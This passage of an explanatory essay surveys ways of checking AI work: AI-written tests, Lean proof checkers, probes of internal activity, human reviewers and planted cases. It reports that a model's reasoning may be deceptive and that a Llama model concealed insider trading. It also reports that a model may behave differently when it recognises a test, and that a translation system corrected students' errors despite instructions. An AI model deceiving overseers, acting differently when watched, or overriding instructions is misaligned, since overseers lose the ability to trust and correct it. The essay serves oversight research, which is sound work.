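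Starting a new conversation did not solve the problem if the model could still see the code. Models given both the description and the code in a new conversation caught about 13 percentage points fewer faults than models given only the description. Writing more tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly 7,800 tests with one technique that included the code and about 4,400 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Most of the test sets ran more than 95% of the lines in the programs, so the faulty lines usually ran. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the expected answers in the tests were often wrong.

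Even the better arrangement missed three quarters of the faults. This is partly because the researchers chose hard ones, but a model may also misread a task in the same way twice. No model in the experiment wrote tests for another model's programs, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

AI-written tests can still be valuable. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they caught 20 of 29 real bugs from the history of Python programs, while the existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison probably understates how well human-written tests work, because a bug is more likely to end up in released software if the existing tests miss it. But it suggests that a fresh set of tests is worth having. New tests are most useful if their author works from the requirements before seeing the code, and if the coding agent cannot change the tests afterwards.

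### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a program called the kernel can check every step. The kernel is ordinary software, not trained on text, so it does not have a language model's blind spots. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

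The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a Lean version of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, but this version is true for a trivial reason and has nothing to do with the theorem.

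Adding more proof checkers cannot correct a wrong statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. All six checkers worked correctly and accepted a proof of the misstated version. Like the three reviewers with one forged invoice, they all relied on the same faulty input.

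Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. For one paper on an algebra question open since 1960, the code proved a corollary instead of the main theorem.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

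A proof in Lean may also differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty proof, which factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof, so the Lean check did not reveal the error. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One step in OpenAI's written proof relies on a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. The theorem stands because Lean checked it, but that check does not show that every step in the written proof is right.

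A translator that corrects errors is a serious problem when the aim is to find them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes an AI system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that Lean would not accept, and the system corrected it despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. The overall rate of unfaithful translations was only 3.5%, which obscures how much worse the system did on the steps that most needed checking.

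### Can proof checkers fail together?

Proof checkers can also have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a false proof, produced with AI assistance, that both the Lean kernel and an independently written checker accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, attributes this to two unrelated bugs. A third checker had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

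In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of extra checkers. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had passed, and he compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, De Moura reported evidence that partly answers this objection. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had since found several other mistakes in the Lean kernel, and the independent checker caught all of them. It had missed the false proof only because the copy in use was a week old and lacked a recent fix.

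Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that its method is consistent. A compiler bug could still make this checker fail, so there is a second version in a different programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bug. But the official Lean kernel checks the consistency proof, so the new checker is not completely independent of that kernel.

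Breitner (2026), the programmer who supervised this work, wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used his checker as one safeguard. For most users, a wrong theorem statement is probably a greater danger than a faulty kernel.

### Reading a model's internal activity

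A model's written reasoning may leave out important factors, or even be deceptive, so researchers can instead examine the numbers the model computes as it works. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in these numbers. Researchers record the numbers while the model gives honest answers and while it gives dishonest ones, then find the direction in which the two sets differ most reliably.

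Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes on a Llama model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) and tested them in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still considered the probes insufficient as a robust defence.

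A probe does not rely on the model's account of itself, but it depends on examples labelled by people or other models. If another language model labels a subtle deception as honest, the probe will learn the same mistake. A language model can also make similar mistakes when researchers use it to describe internal patterns, which they often do because there are too many patterns for people to interpret by hand.

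A more basic limit is that probes for deception would not catch an honest mistake that an agent and its checker share. A model that has learned an outdated tax rule, for example, believes its answer in whatever sense a model can, so it produces no sign of deception when it applies the rule. Such probes could still be useful against an agent that hides misconduct.

### People as checkers

Adding a human checker does not guarantee an independent judgement. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied the use of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a person overseeing an agent needs to know what it can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, be able to control it and have time to intervene. They also point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

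A person who checks an AI's work may fail mainly where the AI has failed. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 of 100 bad invoices, and a clerk working alone misses 20% of bad invoices, independently of the AI. The clerk would catch 16 of the 20 that the AI missed, and 4 would get through. But if seeing the AI's approval raises the clerk's miss rate on those 20 to 60%, 12 will get through. The clerk's overall accuracy might still improve, because agreeing with the AI is usually right.

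Experiments have found large effects of this kind. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

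AI errors may spread less easily to a whole crowd. Spiro, who found that three models made highly correlated forecasting errors, also tested whether those errors had reached human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. From the start of that month to February 2023, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts, but both were also moving towards the truth as events unfolded. After accounting for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models predicted a further move towards the models of only about 0.2 points (plausible range −0.3 to 0.7).

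This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the site's median hardly moves if only a few people copy an AI. The models in the comparison also did not exist in early 2023, so nobody could have consulted them then.

One way to keep a person's judgement separate from an AI's is to ask for it before showing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, compared designs that made people think first, including this one, with designs that just showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to think first, but they liked those designs least. Similarly, Konstantinou and colleagues found that language models wrote better tests before seeing the code.

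Having the clerk judge before seeing the AI's verdict helps only if the firm keeps the clerk's first verdict. If the clerk can change it after seeing the AI's approval, the firm should record both verdicts and send disagreements to someone else. Even then, a human reviewer may have learned the same outdated rule as the model, since models learn from what people write.

### Planting bad cases

A firm can measure any checker's conditional miss rate by adding known bad cases to its ordinary work and counting how many it misses. The staff who plant the cases should not tell the people doing the checking which ones they are, and must remove them before anyone acts on them, for example by paying a planted invoice.

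Small numbers of planted cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If a checker misses 10 out of 100, its true miss rate on cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If it misses none out of n, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about:

3 / n

A firm would therefore need about 300 planted cases without a miss to be confident that the rate is below 1%.

Planted cases can also show whether two checkers tend to miss the same errors. If a clerk and a model each miss 20 of 200 planted invoices, and their misses are independent, about 2 invoices should get past both. If 11 did, that would be a warning that their failures are correlated.

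The main weakness of the method is that people can plant only the errors they think of. These may be easier to catch than the producer's own errors, as the deliberate fakes in *HALLMARK* were. Planted cases can also be too obvious, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Using errors that the producer really made, as Konstantinou and colleagues did with faulty programs, avoids some of these problems, but it is limited to errors that somebody or some test has already found.

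A firm should therefore use several kinds of planted case and report the miss rate for each. Having people thoroughly examine a random sample of approved work may uncover kinds of error that nobody planted.

### What the remedies cost

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month. A program could compare all their account numbers with the supplier list in seconds. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 1,700 hours, or the time of more than ten full-time staff. Examining a random sample of 300 would take 50 hours. The remedies also differ in how much work they need before the first case:

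| Remedy | Cost of setting it up | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record | Keeping the record accurate and out of the requester's control | Almost nothing, but payment may have to wait for a delivery |
| Tests | Working out the right answers without relying on the code | Usually very little |
| Formal proof | Writing an exact statement and having people read it | From seconds to hours on a large computer |
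| Reading internal activity | Access to the model's internals and good labelled examples | Little more than running the model |
| An independent person | Training, authority and access to the evidence | Minutes to days of work |
| Planted cases | Making realistic cases and keeping them from doing harm | A small share of the checker's time |

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to write formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 years of work in total to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Xena reports that checking this code used up the memory on one machine and required borrowing another with 96 processor cores. But AI has not reduced the work of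 reading the statement being proved, because a person who leaves that to another model is again relying on a model's judgement.

Most of a firm's decisions can't be stated precisely enough to prove correct, so checking them against a separate record is usually the best place to start. This can cost less than a second AI reviewer, and it catches forgeries that another model reading the same invoice would miss. People's time is the most expensive item in the table, and a firm gets more from it when reviewers examine a random sample thoroughly than when they glance at every invoice the AI has approved.
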